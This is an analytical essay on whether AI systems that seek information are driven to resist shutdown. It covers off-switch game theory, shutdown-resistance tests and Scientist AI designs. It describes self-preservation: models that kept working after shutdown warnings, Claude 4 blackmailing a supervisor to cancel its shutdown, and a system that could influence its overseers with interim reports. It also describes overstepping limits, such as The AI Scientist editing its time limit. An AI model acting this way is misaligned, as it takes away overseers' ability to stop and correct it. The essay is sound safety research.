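A permanent shutdown would stop an information-seeking system from learning everything it still expected to learn, and it would also keep a system with almost any other goal from pursuing it. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, made this argument at a conference in March 2008, using the example of a chess-playing robot. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he reasons that the robot plays no more games once someone turns it off or destroys it. Allowing that would score very badly by the robot's own measure, so the robot will act to prevent it.

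Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes the same point about a robot that fetches coffee. In slides on the Future of Life Institute's website (2019), he writes, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he describes a toy problem where fetching coffee is the only source of reward. A person has some chance of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best plan includes pressing the button, however small the chance of being switched off. This assumes that pressing it has no downside for the robot. If pressing it delayed the coffee, a small enough risk would not be worth removing.

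Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, discusses an objection to the general argument from the philosopher Gallow, who considers agents with randomly selected desires and concludes that the odds of such an agent promoting its own survival are no better than even. Clark replies that some goals can only be reached if the agent keeps running, so shutdown is a loss for those goals, whatever is true of goals in general. A campaign-level information objective is such a goal, because the system gets no more results after termination.

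### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned the argument into a model with two players, a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human. It aims to do what is best for her, but it does not know U. It moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch. It can propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. Or it can switch itself off. Both players receive the same payoff:

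| Robot's move | If the human would switch it off | If the human would let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The incentive to wait, Δ, is the expected value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative. If π(U) is the probability that the human lets the robot go ahead with an action worth U, then

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}

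where E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs. A positive Δ means that the robot does best to leave the switch alone.

Theorem 1 covers a rational human, who lets the action go ahead exactly when U is at least zero. Δ is then never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example of Russell's. A software assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice, and believes the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. Even an assistant that is 90% sure she wants the hotel, with values between −10 and 90, does slightly better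 by asking than by booking at once (40.5 against 40).

Corollary 1 states that if a robot is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the human is rational. The robot has nothing to learn from her decision, so any chance that she decides wrongly makes waiting worse than the best alternative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a robot defers because it is uncertain about what the human wants and trusts her to choose accordingly. They illustrate misplaced trust with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler does not.

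A further result shows how the two sources combine. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ² × (how strongly the human's approval responds to U) − |μ| × (chance that she overrules the robot's best guess)

The second term is what the robot would lose if the switch were triggered at random, for example by lightning. The first term makes up for this loss only if the robot is uncertain and the human's decisions depend on how good the action is.

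Designers cannot simply make the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Exaggerating the uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

### Replacing the human's utility with information

The robot in this game aims to serve the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not consider a system that pursues information for its own sake, so applying their equation to such a system extends their model.

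Suppose a system's known objective is the total information from its campaign, and let V be the continuation value. Acting at once means carrying on with the switch disabled, which is worth V. If the system leaves the switch alone, people stop the campaign with probability p, for reasons such as cost or safety that do not depend on V. Putting V in place of U, and 1 − p in place of π, gives

Δ = (1 − p) × V − V = −pV

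Waiting therefore loses pV compared with acting at once, the same expected loss as from an experiment that has a chance p of ending the campaign. The result about lightning agrees, because people's approval does not respond to V and only the second term remains. (The paper also prints a special formula for a robot that is certain of U, but its two cases appear to be interchanged. Taken literally, it would give this system a reason to wait.)

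People who stop a valuable action in a laboratory may be sensible, though Corollary 1 describes them as irrational. A manager who ends a campaign because the reagents are dangerous has made a good decision. But an objective that counts only information assigns no value to avoiding the danger, so under that objective the decision is as arbitrary as a lightning strike that ends the campaign.

In the original game, uncertainty gives the assistant a reason to ask Alice, because the booking might be bad for her. An information-seeking system may also be unsure how much it has left to learn, for example because it does not know how many samples remain. But expected information is never negative, so people have no bad outcome to save the system from. Making the system less sure of V therefore gives it no reason to wait.

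This changes if the objective subtracts the cost of experiments. Suppose the remaining 2 bits will cost the equivalent of either 1 bit or 2.5 bits, with equal probability, and only the people in the laboratory know which. Continuing without consulting them is worth 2 − 1.75 = 0.25 bits on average. If they stop the campaign only when it is not worth its cost, letting them decide is worth 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 bits, so the system does better by deferring to them. The system is now uncertain in the way the off-switch game requires, but only about costs that its objective counts.

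### What it is worth to disable the switch

In the eight-hypothesis example with three rounds, giving up a round to prevent a shutdown was worthwhile only if the chance of being stopped exceeded one half. If the system can disable the switch without giving up a round, it gets all 3 bits, and any positive chance of being stopped makes disabling the switch worthwhile.

Between these cases, disabling the switch is worthwhile when pV is greater than the information the system loses by disabling it. Suppose it loses half a bit. After the first test, with 2 bits left, disabling the switch is worthwhile if the chance of an immediate shutdown is above 25%. After the second test, with 1 bit left, the chance has to be above 50%.

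Clark cites theorems by the philosopher Elliott Thornley in which more patient agents will give up more to influence a shutdown button. For an information seeker, patience corresponds to the discount factor. With twenty one-bit experiments ahead and a 10% chance that people will stop the campaign before the next one, a system that does not discount future information would give up as much as 2 bits to prevent the shutdown. With a discount factor of 0.9 it would give up at most 0.88 bits, and with 0.5 only 0.2.

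The system can also gain by making people less likely to use a working switch. Clark's list of possible responses to human control includes complying with it, becoming indispensable and influencing the people who have that control. In a laboratory, promising interim reports might reduce the chance of a shutdown from 30% to 10%. With 2 bits left to learn, that would raise the system's expected information gain by 0.4 bits, whether or not the reports are accurate. This kind of interference is harder to detect because it leaves no disabled switch for people to find.

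### Information as a means and as the goal

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their Theorem 1 to a result in decision theory, that free information never makes a decision worse on average. The assistant values Alice's answer because what it reveals about her preferences can change what the assistant should do. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a system which values information would be especially willing to wait for a human decision. If Alice has a 40% chance of saying no, her answer contains 0.97 bits and improves the expected outcome by 8 units. If the chance is 10%, her answer contains 0.47 bits but improves the expected outcome by only half a unit.

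If a system's goal is to gain information, a human's decision to switch it off is at most one more observation, which has value only if it bears on the question the system is studying. For example, a system that studies yeast genes learns nothing about them when a manager closes the laboratory to save money.

An idealised knowledge-seeking agent is trying to identify its whole environment, including people, so it could also learn from their decision about whether to shut it down. If it expects a shutdown with probability 10%, their decision could provide up to 0.47 bits. With 2 bits left to learn, it would lose only 0.2 bits on average by waiting, so curiosity about the decision could in principle be a reason to wait. This reason is weak, because the decision adds nothing to the total if later observations would reveal the same facts about people. And if the agent stops before it can record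 a shutdown, it can only observe permission to continue. That observation has a 90% chance of happening and moves the agent's beliefs by at most 0.15 bits, so it is worth at most 0.14 bits on average, less than the 0.2 bits the agent would lose.

The agent would do better to disable the switch and then ask, because it would hear the answer and could carry on either way. Neth distinguishes learning what someone wants from deferring to them, since an agent that defers gives up the option of ignoring the answer. He shows that even an assistant that cares only about Alice can have reason to learn what she wants without deferring to her. Suppose it is 90% sure that she wants the hotel, but there is a small chance that her answer might mislead it, perhaps because she is lying or it mishears her. If that chance is above about 1.2%, the assistant does better to book without asking. It would still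 listen to her answer if it could book the hotel anyway.

Neth also argues that some AI systems might not value learning, because they could follow a decision rule that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes or be unsure that they will update their beliefs correctly. An objective that counts information makes the first half of the off-switch argument easier to satisfy, because it gives the system a direct reason to listen to people, but it doesn't give the system a reason to obey them.

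Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their model, which is that the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. With other sources of information, even a robot that serves the human might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

### People who stop only what is not worth continuing

The loss pV assumes that people's reasons for stopping are unrelated to information. If they stop a campaign only when there is nothing left to learn from it, the system loses nothing by waiting. But Δ is then zero, so the system is indifferent. Any small disadvantage to waiting, such as the time it takes to get a reply, would make it prefer to disable the switch.

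People may also come close to this standard without meeting it. Suppose the system thinks it is equally likely to have 2 bits or 0.1 bits left to learn. The people in charge know which, and they stop 2% of campaigns with 2 bits left and 60% of those with 0.1 bits left. The expected loss is 0.02 bits from the first kind and 0.03 from the second, or 0.05 in total. If they stopped campaigns at the same average rate of 31% regardless of value, the expected loss would be 0.33 bits. People's good judgement about what is still worth learning can therefore remove most of the system's incentive to interfere, if the system's model represents that judgement.

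Clark identifies a different exception. An agent that is certain of its objective can still benefit from oversight if it expects people to catch mistakes in how it pursues that objective. For example, suppose there is a 20% chance that a system's next step contains an error that would ruin the campaign. If the system waits for review, people would correct half of these errors, which reduces the chance of ruin to 10%, but they might also end the campaign for unrelated reasons, with probability p. With 2 bits at stake, acting at once is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 bits, and waiting is worth (1 − p) × 0.9 × 2 bits. Waiting is better if p is below about 11%.

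Waiting can be better for the system because people correct the error and let the campaign continue. If they could only shut the system down for good, catching the error would save the equipment but bring the system no more results, so it would never do better by waiting. A system that values only its own information can therefore have a reason to accept a pause button but avoid a permanent off switch.

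### Other beliefs and other human errors

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped two of the original assumptions, that the robot's belief follows a bell curve and that human errors follow a particular formula. In their version, acting at once is better than waiting when

(chance the action is good) × (chance people wrongly block it) × (average gain) > (chance the action is bad) × (chance people rightly block it) × (average harm)

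This inequality follows from the paper's proof, although the printed theorem and corollary appear to mix up some of the terms. For a system that values only information, the right side is always zero, because no campaign has a negative value. The left side is positive whenever people might stop a campaign that could still yield information. The incentive to disable the switch therefore does not depend on the shape of the system's beliefs.

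The formula treats all good actions alike. For people who mostly stop campaigns with only 0.1 bits left, it would give a loss of 0.33 bits instead of 0.05. The original equation handles this case better because it lets the chance of approval vary with the value of the action.

### When people and the system know different things

In the original game, the human has all the information the robot has. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) gave each player private information and found that an AI may do best to bypass even a perfectly rational human who shares its goal.

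In one example, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The code for the job is either old or new, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely:

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human cannot tell whether its code is old or new. She does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives them an average payoff of 1. Their average payoff rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new, because she can then infer from its waiting that the code is new.

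Garber and colleagues also prove that if one player's observations add nothing to the other's, the better-informed player can make every decision. This limits the exception for people who stop only uninformative campaigns. A system calculates its continuation value from its own beliefs, and the people in charge may know much less about how much is left to learn. Even if they fully shared its objective, it would need to wait for them only if they knew something relevant that it did not, such as a fault in the instrument.

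Giving people more information can reduce their control over an assistant. In a variant of the file example with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waited for the human when she was poorly informed, but ran some code without asking once she knew the exact version. The average payoff rose from 1 to 1.33, which benefited them both. If the assistant can report everything it has observed, there is always a best arrangement in which it waits every time. When communication is limited, however, allowing one extra message can make an assistant that always waited almost never wait.

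Some people overlook what the assistant's decision to ask reveals. Better information can then lead them to worse decisions, which may give the assistant a reason to keep them less informed.

All these results assume that the human and the AI want the same outcome. If a laboratory cares about cost and safety while its system values only information, a full report helps people make a better decision for the laboratory, but the system still loses out when they decide to stop.

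### When people state their preferences first

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, added a step in which the human tells the robot about her preferences before it moves. In their example, she compares risottos with different amounts of butter, and the robot uses her choices to estimate how much she would like a new recipe. It can then make the dish, do nothing or leave the decision to her.

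Benavoli and colleagues confirmed the earlier results in this setting. If the human sometimes chooses wrongly and the robot is certain of her tastes, deferring to her is never optimal. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which robots learned from 30 imperfect choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the human's tastes never deferred to her, while three methods that kept track of uncertainty did so in some cases. For this reason, they recommend that AI systems represent their uncertainty.

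For an information seeker, learning people's preferences can have the opposite effect. A message that they dislike the campaign raises the system's estimate of p but does not change V, because their preferences are not part of the objective. If the estimate rises from 10% to 60% with 2 bits left, the loss from waiting grows from 0.2 bits to 1.2. An honest warning that a shutdown is likely would therefore strengthen the system's reason to disable the switch.

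*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds an explicit shutdown instruction to the human's message. In its model, the robot's payoff depends on how well human preferences are satisfied, so the instruction can directly affect what the robot should do. An information objective isn't tied to those preferences, so the instruction would matter to the system only as a forecast of what may happen next.

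*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the model to many steps. At each step, an AI either acts alone or asks for oversight. The AI learns to ask because of how the designers set its rewards, so it does not need to be uncertain about human preferences. If the designers rewarded only information, the AI would ask only when oversight helped it learn more.

Waiting for an answer can also leave the system worse off, whatever the answer is. Benavoli and colleagues show that if sending messages reduces utility, a robot that is certain of the human's preferences never defers, even to a perfectly rational human. In a campaign, waiting may use up time for testing. Suppose the system has completed the first of its three tests, and waiting for permission would take up one of the two remaining rounds. It would lose 1 bit by asking, even if people were certain to say yes.

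## Do the AI systems that now choose or run experiments resist being stopped?

We expect an information-seeking system to resist being stopped only if its objective counts later experiments and it can affect the chance that they continue. Programs that explicitly maximise information usually cannot, because they only choose the next measurement. Language-model agents that write and run their own code can do much more, but they have no objective measured in information. Some language models have interfered with a shutdown in tests, but they had unfinished tasks at the time, which explains their behaviour at least as well as valuing information does.

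### Ibis0 looks one experiment ahead

Igoe and colleagues trained a model called Ibis0 to judge biological hypotheses. A typical hypothesis is that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in one line of cancer cells. To rate a candidate experiment, a second model writes two imagined results, one that supports the claim the experiment tests and one that does not. Ibis0 updates its probability for the hypothesis on each result, and the program averages the entropy that would remain, weighted by how likely each result is. The program picks the experiment with the lowest average, looks up the published result and repeats the process.

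In the first round, the method beat the best frontier model choosing experiments directly by a factor of about 2.5, though the two tied on one of the three kinds of data. Over a longer series, the method needed roughly 30–40% fewer experiments than random selection to reach a given level of confidence in the right answer, but it was only slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5 choosing directly. Igoe and colleagues measured information gain in every case with a version of Ibis0, which makes the comparison consistent but may favour experiments chosen using Ibis0's own beliefs.

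The method selects one experiment at a time, for up to sixteen rounds. Its formula has no term for what a result would make possible later, so if people stopped the series after any round, this would not count as a loss under the objective.

The search for information takes place in a short calculation outside the language model, and anyone who wanted the system to value later experiments would have to rewrite that calculation. The model itself does not pursue information. Its training rewarded accurate probabilities, regardless of their effect on the entropy. When the researchers asked Ibis0 to pick an experiment directly, it did no better than the other models they asked.

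### Policies trained on a whole campaign

Deep Adaptive Design, which Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021, does have an objective that covers the whole campaign. During training, which is simulated, the program draws a possible true answer from the prior, has a neural network choose a set number of experiments, simulates their results, and adjusts the network to increase the total information from the series. The network no longer changes during the real campaign. It takes the results so far as input and outputs the next experiment within milliseconds.

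Foster and colleagues illustrate the benefit of looking ahead with the problem of dividing a line as evenly as possible with two cuts. A rule that plans one cut at a time makes the first cut in the middle, so the second leaves pieces of a half, a quarter and a quarter. Planning both cuts together gives three equal pieces. If a hidden point is equally likely to lie anywhere on the line, learning which piece contains it gives 1.5 bits of information with the one-at-a-time cuts and 1.58 bits with the cuts planned together.

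The gap can be much larger in a long campaign. Blau, Bonilla and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Sequential Experimental Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to locate two hidden signal sources on a plane by choosing where to take 30 noisy measurements. Converted into bits, their lower estimates of the total information are:

| Method | Information after 30 measurements |
|---|---|
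| Reinforcement learning on the total | 16.9 bits |
| Deep Adaptive Design | 15.8 bits |
| One-step selection | 11.2 bits |
| Random measurements | 2.3 bits |

The upper estimates for the first two methods are almost equal, so the difference between them may be small, but both are far ahead of one-step selection.

Deep Adaptive Design, which plans ahead, gained less information than the one-step methods over the first few measurements but overtook them later. Stopping the campaign during those first measurements would therefore have left it with less information than a one-step method. Planning ahead doesn't always have this drawback, since the reinforcement-learning policy led at every stage.

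Neither policy can prevent an early stop, because each can only choose the coordinates of the next measurement, and that choice doesn't affect how long the campaign runs. Every simulated campaign also ran to its thirtieth measurement, so training never included an early stop that the policies could learn to avoid.

The objective would penalize the risk of losing the sensor if the simulation included one. Blau and colleagues prove that, without discounting, their reward matches the estimate of total information. Their reinforcement-learning policy gains an average of 0.56 bits per measurement. If one location had a 10% chance of destroying the sensor, measuring there at the start would reduce the expected total by up to 1.7 bits, or about three average measurements. Training with that hazard would favor policies that measure there late in the campaign or not at all.

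Later methods also choose experiments without controlling how many there are. *Step-DAD* (2025) describes a policy that keeps training during the real campaign, using each batch of results to improve its plan for the remaining experiments. Unlike the original method, it is still optimising for future information when people might stop it, but it can only improve a rule for choosing experiments.

*Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trained policy to which experimenters can give extra knowledge, such as data from earlier participants in a psychology study. A filter discards any of this knowledge that conflicts with the new results. The stated objective is the total information gained over a fixed number of rounds, but the printed training formula weights each choice only by the information gained in its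 own round. If training follows this formula, an experiment gets no credit for helping later rounds gain information, so the policy may plan ahead less than the objective suggests.

Cheng and Huan trained a policy that decides when to end its campaign. When measurements were free, it learned to continue to the maximum of three, as the calculation for free experiments predicts. This was not resistance, because nobody tried to stop it. The policy could end the campaign early, but it had no way to raise the maximum or affect anyone else's decision to stop.

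### The AI Scientist and its time limit

Language-model research agents have a much wider range of actions. The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, proposes ideas in machine learning, edits the code for its experiments, runs them and writes a paper about the results. Sakana's own documents confirm the widely repeated report that it tried to extend a time limit. According to *The AI Scientist* (2024), the technical paper on the system, when experiments ran too long, the system "in some cases" tried to change the limit in the code instead of making the experiment faster. Sakana AI describes one such case on its website and presents it as an attempt by the system to increase its chance of success.

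The time limit ended only the experiment. The AI Scientist was still running, since it went on to edit the code. It had lost the result of one run but could still make changes and get more results, so this was not a termination in the sense used in the argument about campaigns.

Its job was also to edit experimental code, and Sakana AI does not mention any instruction to leave the time limit alone. A human programmer whose test keeps timing out might well make the same change. Other mistakes described in the same paper look like careless programming. In one run, the system wrote code that kept relaunching itself until people had to intervene. In another, it saved a copy of its progress at every step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage, with no obvious benefit to itself.

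Nothing in the design rewards the agent for gaining information. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that tries many variations of its code in four stages and carries the best-performing one forward from each stage. The paper also reports that an automated reviewer gave the system's papers higher marks when the system had more computation for experiments. An agent that aims to produce a good paper therefore has a reason to run longer, even if it places no value on learning.

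Other systems with quite different goals have also got around limits. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collected 26 first-hand accounts of unexpected behaviour, including game-playing systems that exploited loopholes in their rewards and a system that bypassed human oversight in a task with physical objects. Two of its authors also worked on The AI Scientist. Dharna and colleagues conclude that such behaviour is common in modern AI, but their collection cannot show how often it happens because it leaves out runs in which nothing surprising occurred. The accounts do show that a system can get around a limit without valuing information.

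How people set a limit affects what we can learn from an agent's response to it. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes research agents that run studies with human participants. The agent that writes the analysis code is allowed to adjust its own time limit, up to a fixed ceiling. An attempt to exceed that ceiling would be much harder to explain as routine debugging than an extension within it.

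Arxidin and colleagues gave language models a budget and the rule for calculating an experiment's cost. When they asked for complete designs, 715 of 720 answers were readable and within budget. This is weak evidence that models respect a clearly stated limit, because these models had no way to raise the budget and a design that exceeded it would have scored zero.

### Shutdown tests with problems left to solve

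The closest tests of resistance to shutdown involve language models working through a list of problems. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, first reported such tests in 2025 and published a fuller study in 2026. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), by the philosopher Thorstad, reviews their results.

Researchers gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems, which the models requested one at a time. Partway through, the models received a message that the next request would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

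Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance. When the prompt told models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that Grok 4 should comply even if this interrupted its work lowered its rate to 67%, and giving shutdown priority over every other instruction lowered it to 2%.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind proposed in 2025 that much of the effect came from ambiguity. The models were told to finish a task and warned that something would interrupt it, with little guidance on which instruction mattered more. Three leading models stopped resisting when the researchers told them exactly what complying involved. They also stopped resisting when the researchers explained that people would wipe them and replace them with a more capable system.

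That last result is hard to reconcile with a wish to survive, since a model with such a wish should resist most when it expects people to wipe it. It is weaker evidence against an interest in information, because an objective that counts what a successor learns could favour handing over to a more capable one. But a model that only follows clear instructions would behave the same way, and that explanation needs fewer assumptions.

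The Grok 4 results are the strongest evidence against the claim that ambiguity explains all of the resistance to shutdown. Grok 4 resisted in two thirds of runs even when the prompt told it to accept shutdown if this interrupted the task, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. Resistance fell to 2% after one more change to the prompt, which suggests that the model prioritized the task over the shutdown instruction until the prompt ranked them. That would still be a safety problem, because people who need to stop a system may not have worded their instructions so carefully.

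Thorstad objects to drawing broad conclusions from these tests. He argues that they cover only one kind of task, which could not cause serious harm, and that the resistance came largely from one of the thirteen models, Grok 4. The point about Grok 4 holds only for the clearer prompts, since o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often under the original wording. His other objections are stronger, especially for research agents, because a model's behaviour while solving a list of maths problems is weak evidence of how it would behave during a long series of experiments.

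He also discusses a test in which Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This shows that a language model can act against a shutdown by influencing people, which a program choosing coordinates cannot do. But the emails made the shutdown and the means of preventing it unusually prominent, and the test did not vary how much the model could still learn.

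### Finishing a task or gaining information

A model that continues after a shutdown warning may be trying to complete its assignment. Developers train language models to finish what users ask for, so having problems left to solve is reason enough to continue. Solving them also teaches the model almost nothing about the world, because it works out each answer from the problem itself and receives no experimental result that could settle an open question. An agent with a very broad interest in information might still want to see the next problem, but a system that values information about a particular scientific question would lose nothing by stopping.

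The two motives are harder to separate in The AI Scientist's case, because a run that times out leaves a gap in both the agent's knowledge and its paper. The same difficulty arose with the curiosity-driven agents that played Breakout, whose score and survival rose together.

An experiment could separate them by varying how much work remains independently of how much there is left to learn. Suppose agents work on the eight-hypothesis question, which three even splits settle. One group of agents has an assignment of eight tests, so after the third they still have five to run but nothing more to learn. Another group has an assignment of only one test. After running it they have finished their work, but 2 bits of uncertainty remain and the equipment is still available. Two further groups complete the comparison. The researchers then announce a shutdown, and the two explanations predict different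 patterns:

| | Assigned tests remain | No assigned tests remain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits left to learn | Both predict resistance | Only valuing information predicts resistance |
| Nothing left to learn | Only finishing the task predicts resistance | Neither predicts resistance |

The maths problems belong roughly in the lower left of this table. Resistance to being stopped on such problems supports the idea that models value finishing the task, and would be surprising if they valued only information about a specific question.

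The researchers could also measure how much information an agent will give up to avoid being stopped. For example, they could let it cancel a likely shutdown by agreeing to continue with a less precise instrument. If the chance of shutdown is 50%, an agent that maximises information should give up at most 1 bit when 2 bits remain, half a bit when 1 bit remains, and nothing once it knows the answer. An agent trying to finish its assignment should respond to the number of tests left, even if the information they offer stays the same.

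For a fair comparison, the shutdown instruction has to be equally clear to every group, because wording alone changed the rate of resistance from around 90% to almost zero in two of the models Palisade tested. The agents should report their probabilities for the eight hypotheses before the announcement, because an agent that has misunderstood the results may think it still has something to learn. They also need to know that the shutdown is permanent and that nobody will continue the work. Otherwise, an agent that values information might have no reason to object.

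Researchers must not instruct the agent to learn as much as possible. If they do, gaining information is the task, and resistance to being stopped would show only that the agent was following instructions. They could then rewrite the instruction and see whether the behaviour changes.

Researchers could compare language-model agents with a policy trained directly to maximize total information. They could take a program like the one Blau and colleagues built, add shutdowns to the simulation, and give the program an action that makes shutdown less likely but uses up a measurement. Because the program's objective is known, its choices would show how a trained policy behaves when information is its only incentive. If it used the action often when much remained to be learned and rarely near the end, the researchers could check whether language-model agents do the same.

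## Can a system be built to seek information without caring whether it is stopped?

For an information-seeking system, the risk that an experiment will end the campaign lowers that experiment's value by γ × q × V′, the discounted chance of termination times the value of the information still to come. To keep shutdowns from adding to this loss, designers can either shorten the horizon so that the objective counts no later information, or keep a long horizon and change how the objective treats a shutdown. In theory, either change can remove the incentive to avoid shutdown, but some versions also make the system inefficient or give it too little incentive to protect its equipment.

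### Scoring one experiment at a time

Under one-step selection, a system values only the information it gains from the next experiment. After it has the result, a shutdown removes nothing its objective includes, so the system has no reason to prevent it.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of scoring in its plan for a safer research tool called Scientist AI. The system would form theories to explain its data and would answer questions with probabilities, without pursuing goals in the world. Its experiment generator would propose tests that help tell the theories apart. People would run or simulate the tests and add the results to the data, and the cycle would begin again.

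To train the generator cheaply, the developers would first train another network to estimate how much an experiment would teach. Its training examples come from simulation. The current generator proposes an experiment, the system draws a theory according to its probability, and it then draws a result that the theory would predict. The network learns to predict

log₂ [ P(result | theory, experiment) / P(result | experiment) ]

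The average of this quantity is the expected information gain.

The generator samples from the possible experiments, proposing more informative ones more often but not always the most informative one. If the probabilities were exactly proportional to the information gained, a generator choosing between an even split of eight hypotheses (1 bit) and a test that singles out one of them (0.54 bits) would pick the even split 65% of the time. The Scientist AI also acts as a guardrail, estimating the chance of harm and rejecting proposals that are too dangerous.

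Two further rules limit what the system could do to protect a campaign. It keeps no memory between questions, so it cannot carry a plan from one experiment to the next. Bengio and colleagues also worry that it might propose tampering with its information sources, so they would exclude such actions from the experiments it can consider.

### Training a predictor without feedback from its effects

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter account of the design. It is an overview for LawZero, the nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded to develop the system. In this account, the system performs no experiments and has no drive to resolve uncertainty by intervening in the world. If two theories explain the past data equally well, it averages their predictions and does not look for a test that would separate them.

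This relies on a training rule called consequence invariance, under which the training signal must not depend on what happens in the world as a result of the system's predictions. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose, then plays badly for Brazil to make the prediction come true. A predictor that developers reward for its accuracy after release could likewise learn to make its own predictions come true. Under consequence invariance, developers train the predictor only on a fixed set of past data.

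The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) have a separate program act on those forecasts. The program withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the odds of harm too much compared with withholding it.

Consequence invariance also has a mathematical definition. Possible futures that share the same past can be relabelled in any way that leaves their prior probabilities unchanged. The training process is consequence-invariant if no such relabelling affects it, meaning that each update to the predictor is exactly as likely as the matching update to the relabelled predictor.

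In one of their examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast influences the direction. If the predictor is invariant under swapping up and down, any pull it exerts towards +5 from one side must have a mirror image towards −5 from the other. It therefore cannot steer the number to +5 from every starting point. It could still steer the number to zero, because the swap leaves zero unchanged.

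How well this protection works depends on how many such symmetries the world contains, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyse. This matters for shutdown because a future in which the system keeps running differs in many ways besides the label from one in which people stop it. The simpler rule, that no training signal may depend on the effects of deployment, more directly supports the claim that training does not teach the predictor to avoid shutdown.

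An obvious objection is that training could produce a predictor with a hidden aim by accident. Bengio and colleagues reply with a bound:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. The paper argues that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards those errors for their effects. The safety case depends on both numbers being small, which the paper supports by argument, not measurement.

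### Do the two accounts fit together?

The accounts are consistent if they describe different parts of the system. In the 2025 plan, the experiment generator takes its probabilities from the predictor and learns from simulated results. Laboratory results don't affect the predictor until people add new data. The predictor can therefore have no preference about the outcome, even though a separate component uses it to rank experiments. Ibis0 has a similar division, since its search for information takes place outside the language model.

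Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper leaves room for such a component, because it allows the surrounding program to use predicted consequences if its criteria are explicit and people audit them. The data for a later training run can also include what people observe after deployment. However, the generator itself could not follow the training rule in the overview. That rule excludes objectives that optimise for anticipated future performance, and an experiment's expected information gain is a forecast of how much the system's knowledge will improve.

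The overview goes further, claiming that users have no way to give the system a drive to resolve uncertainty. That is hard to reconcile with the 2025 plan. A user who repeatedly asks the system which experiment would be most informative, and then runs it, has built a larger system that seeks information. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do and carrying out the answers.

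LawZero says that its formal safety case does not by itself cover larger agentic systems built on the predictor, and that it is now researching such systems. The program that ranks the experiments determines whether such a system would have a reason to avoid shutdown. If that program added up information over a whole campaign of experiments, the incentive to avoid shutdown would return, even with a perfectly consequence-invariant predictor.

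### What a short horizon costs

In the earlier example with eight hypotheses and three rounds of testing, suppose test A, the even split, has a 50% chance of breaking the equipment (q = 0.5). One-step selection still takes test A first, because it gives 1 bit and the safe test B gives only 0.544. This choice lowers the expected total to 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 bits, from the 2.25 bits expected when starting with B. The system has no reason to protect its equipment or to avoid being switched off, because its objective does not include later results.

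An experiment generator that sampled in proportion to information gain would do slightly better, because it would sometimes propose B. It would gain 2.09 bits on average and break the equipment about 32% of the time.

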